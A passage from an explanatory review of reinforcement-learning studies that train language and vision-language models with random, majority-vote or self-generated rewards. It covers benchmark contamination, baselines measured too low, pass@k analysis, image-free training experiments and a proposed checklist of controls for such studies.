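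Wu and colleagues tested rewards on unseen questions by generating random arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards gave at most small and unstable gains, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. They conclude that contamination was the main cause of the reported gains from random rewards.

The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. Long arithmetic is a different kind of task from competition mathematics, as well as being new to the model, so a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, so it had learned more than a list of answers. Memorised questions and a useful coding habit could both contribute to the improvement.

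### Baselines that are too low

A gain also looks larger than it is when the starting model's score is measured too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards* and three on confidence rewards. Most of the papers reported starting scores well below those from Qwen's developers or from standardised evaluations. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the starting model did when properly evaluated.

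They list mundane causes: unsuitable prompts, faulty extraction of answers, poor sampling temperatures and low limits on response length. Their comparison isn't entirely fair, because some of the official scores came from prompts with worked examples. But adding examples to a prompt takes almost no effort, so a trained model ought to beat the scores obtained that way.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B is unusually sensitive to its prompt. Shao's team reports in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that an irrelevant prompt raised the model's MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as training on random rewards did. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's pretrained models were much less accurate with the official chat template than without it. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy it had without the template.

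### New solutions or a better choice among old ones

Even a genuine gain can mean two things. The model may have learned to solve new problems, or it may find solutions more reliably that it already produced occasionally. Researchers separate these by comparing accuracy in one attempt, called *pass@1*, with the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right, called *pass@k*. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ per attempt,

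$$\mathrm{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a model has a probability $p$ of 0.1 of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) is already 99.9%. Training that raises $p$ to 0.9 makes a single attempt far more reliable but adds almost nothing to pass@64. A large rise in pass@64 would suggest that the model can solve problems it previously could not, although repeated guessing can inflate the measure.

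He and colleagues report the most favourable evidence for new ability. If voting only made a model settle on its most common answers, its accuracy after training couldn't exceed that of the initial model's majority vote. The team trained two models with TTRL on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 for 100 passes and tested them on the same problems:

| Model | Initial majority vote, 1,024 samples | Single attempt after TTRL |
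|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.3% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8% | 68.1% |

He et al. conclude that the trained models solve a broader range of problems. The result shows that training did more than make the models agree with the initial vote, but the right answer may already have been among the 1,024 samples on some problems where it lost the vote. Showing that the problems were new to the model would require comparing pass@1,024 before and after training. The 7B model gained about five problems, on a contest from which it could complete six questions word for word. In the original TTRL paper, the same model reached only 40.2% on this contest, below the vote's 50.8%.

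Evidence from individual problems is less favourable. Lin and colleagues found that 44.5% of problems were already reliably solvable before TTRL, and that their models learned to solve almost no problems they couldn't solve before. Most of the rise in average accuracy came from making the model more consistent on problems it could already solve. Wilson and colleagues found that the majority answer changed from wrong to correct on some problems outside the training set, but they also conclude that training on majority votes mainly improves single attempts.

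Wrong pseudo-labels may also narrow what a model can solve. In a study described by Gupta and Joshi, training models on labels drawn from their own wrong answers reduced pass@k below the starting model's level for every $k$ above 1. By contrast, training with correct rewards in Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average reward above the best of 16 attempts by the original model, although it didn't do so for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

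### Learning about images without seeing them

A vision-language model can improve on an image benchmark without learning anything from images. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (October 2026) trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry questions for 100 GRPO steps, one with the real diagrams, one with plain grey canvases and one with no image. It then tested all versions with real diagrams.

The untrained 3B model scored 17.5%. Training raised this to 41.3% with real diagrams, 31.2% with no images and 30.0% with grey canvases, so training without visual information recovered 52–57% of the gain from real diagrams. For the 7B model, grey canvases recovered 78% of the gain (95% interval 64–92%). The 3B result was similar on questions where the untrained model already gave a readable answer, so better formatting doesn't explain the recovery.

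The models still needed the diagrams during the test. Without them, no version of the 3B model gained more than five points over the untrained model. Training had apparently improved the reasoning that follows perception, so a model could use an image better without extracting more information from it.

Longer training with real diagrams harmed the models' ability to read coordinates from plots. The researchers asked for the coordinates of a named point in two plots that differed in one relevant fact, and counted a pair as correct only if both answers were right. After 400 steps with a trainable image encoder, geometry scores in two runs had risen to 43.6% and 45.3%, but accuracy on these pairs had fallen from 45.5% to about 41%.

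These experiments used correct answers to compute the reward, so they apply to self-rewarded models only by analogy. The analogy is closest for Vision-SR1, which also needs an answer key. Rewarding a model for matching the majority vote encourages it to use the image no more than rewarding it for correct answers does.

### What a convincing study needs

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for training with automatic rewards. Combined with the problems above, it suggests these controls for a study of self-reward:

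- A starting model with a well-chosen prompt, a reliable answer parser and enough room to finish its response.
- Runs with random rewards, format-only rewards and correct answers, all using the same optimiser and training questions.
- At least two model families and several random seeds, with results for the final checkpoint as well as the best one.
- Test questions that are newer than the model's pretraining data, and a check for memorised questions.
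- Accuracy in one attempt and in many, with separate counts of the problems the model gained and lost.
- The self-reward's accuracy on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training, measured against correct answers where they exist.
- Blind human ratings for open-ended tasks, alongside any length-controlled win rate.
- For image tasks, a run that replaces every training image with a grey canvas.
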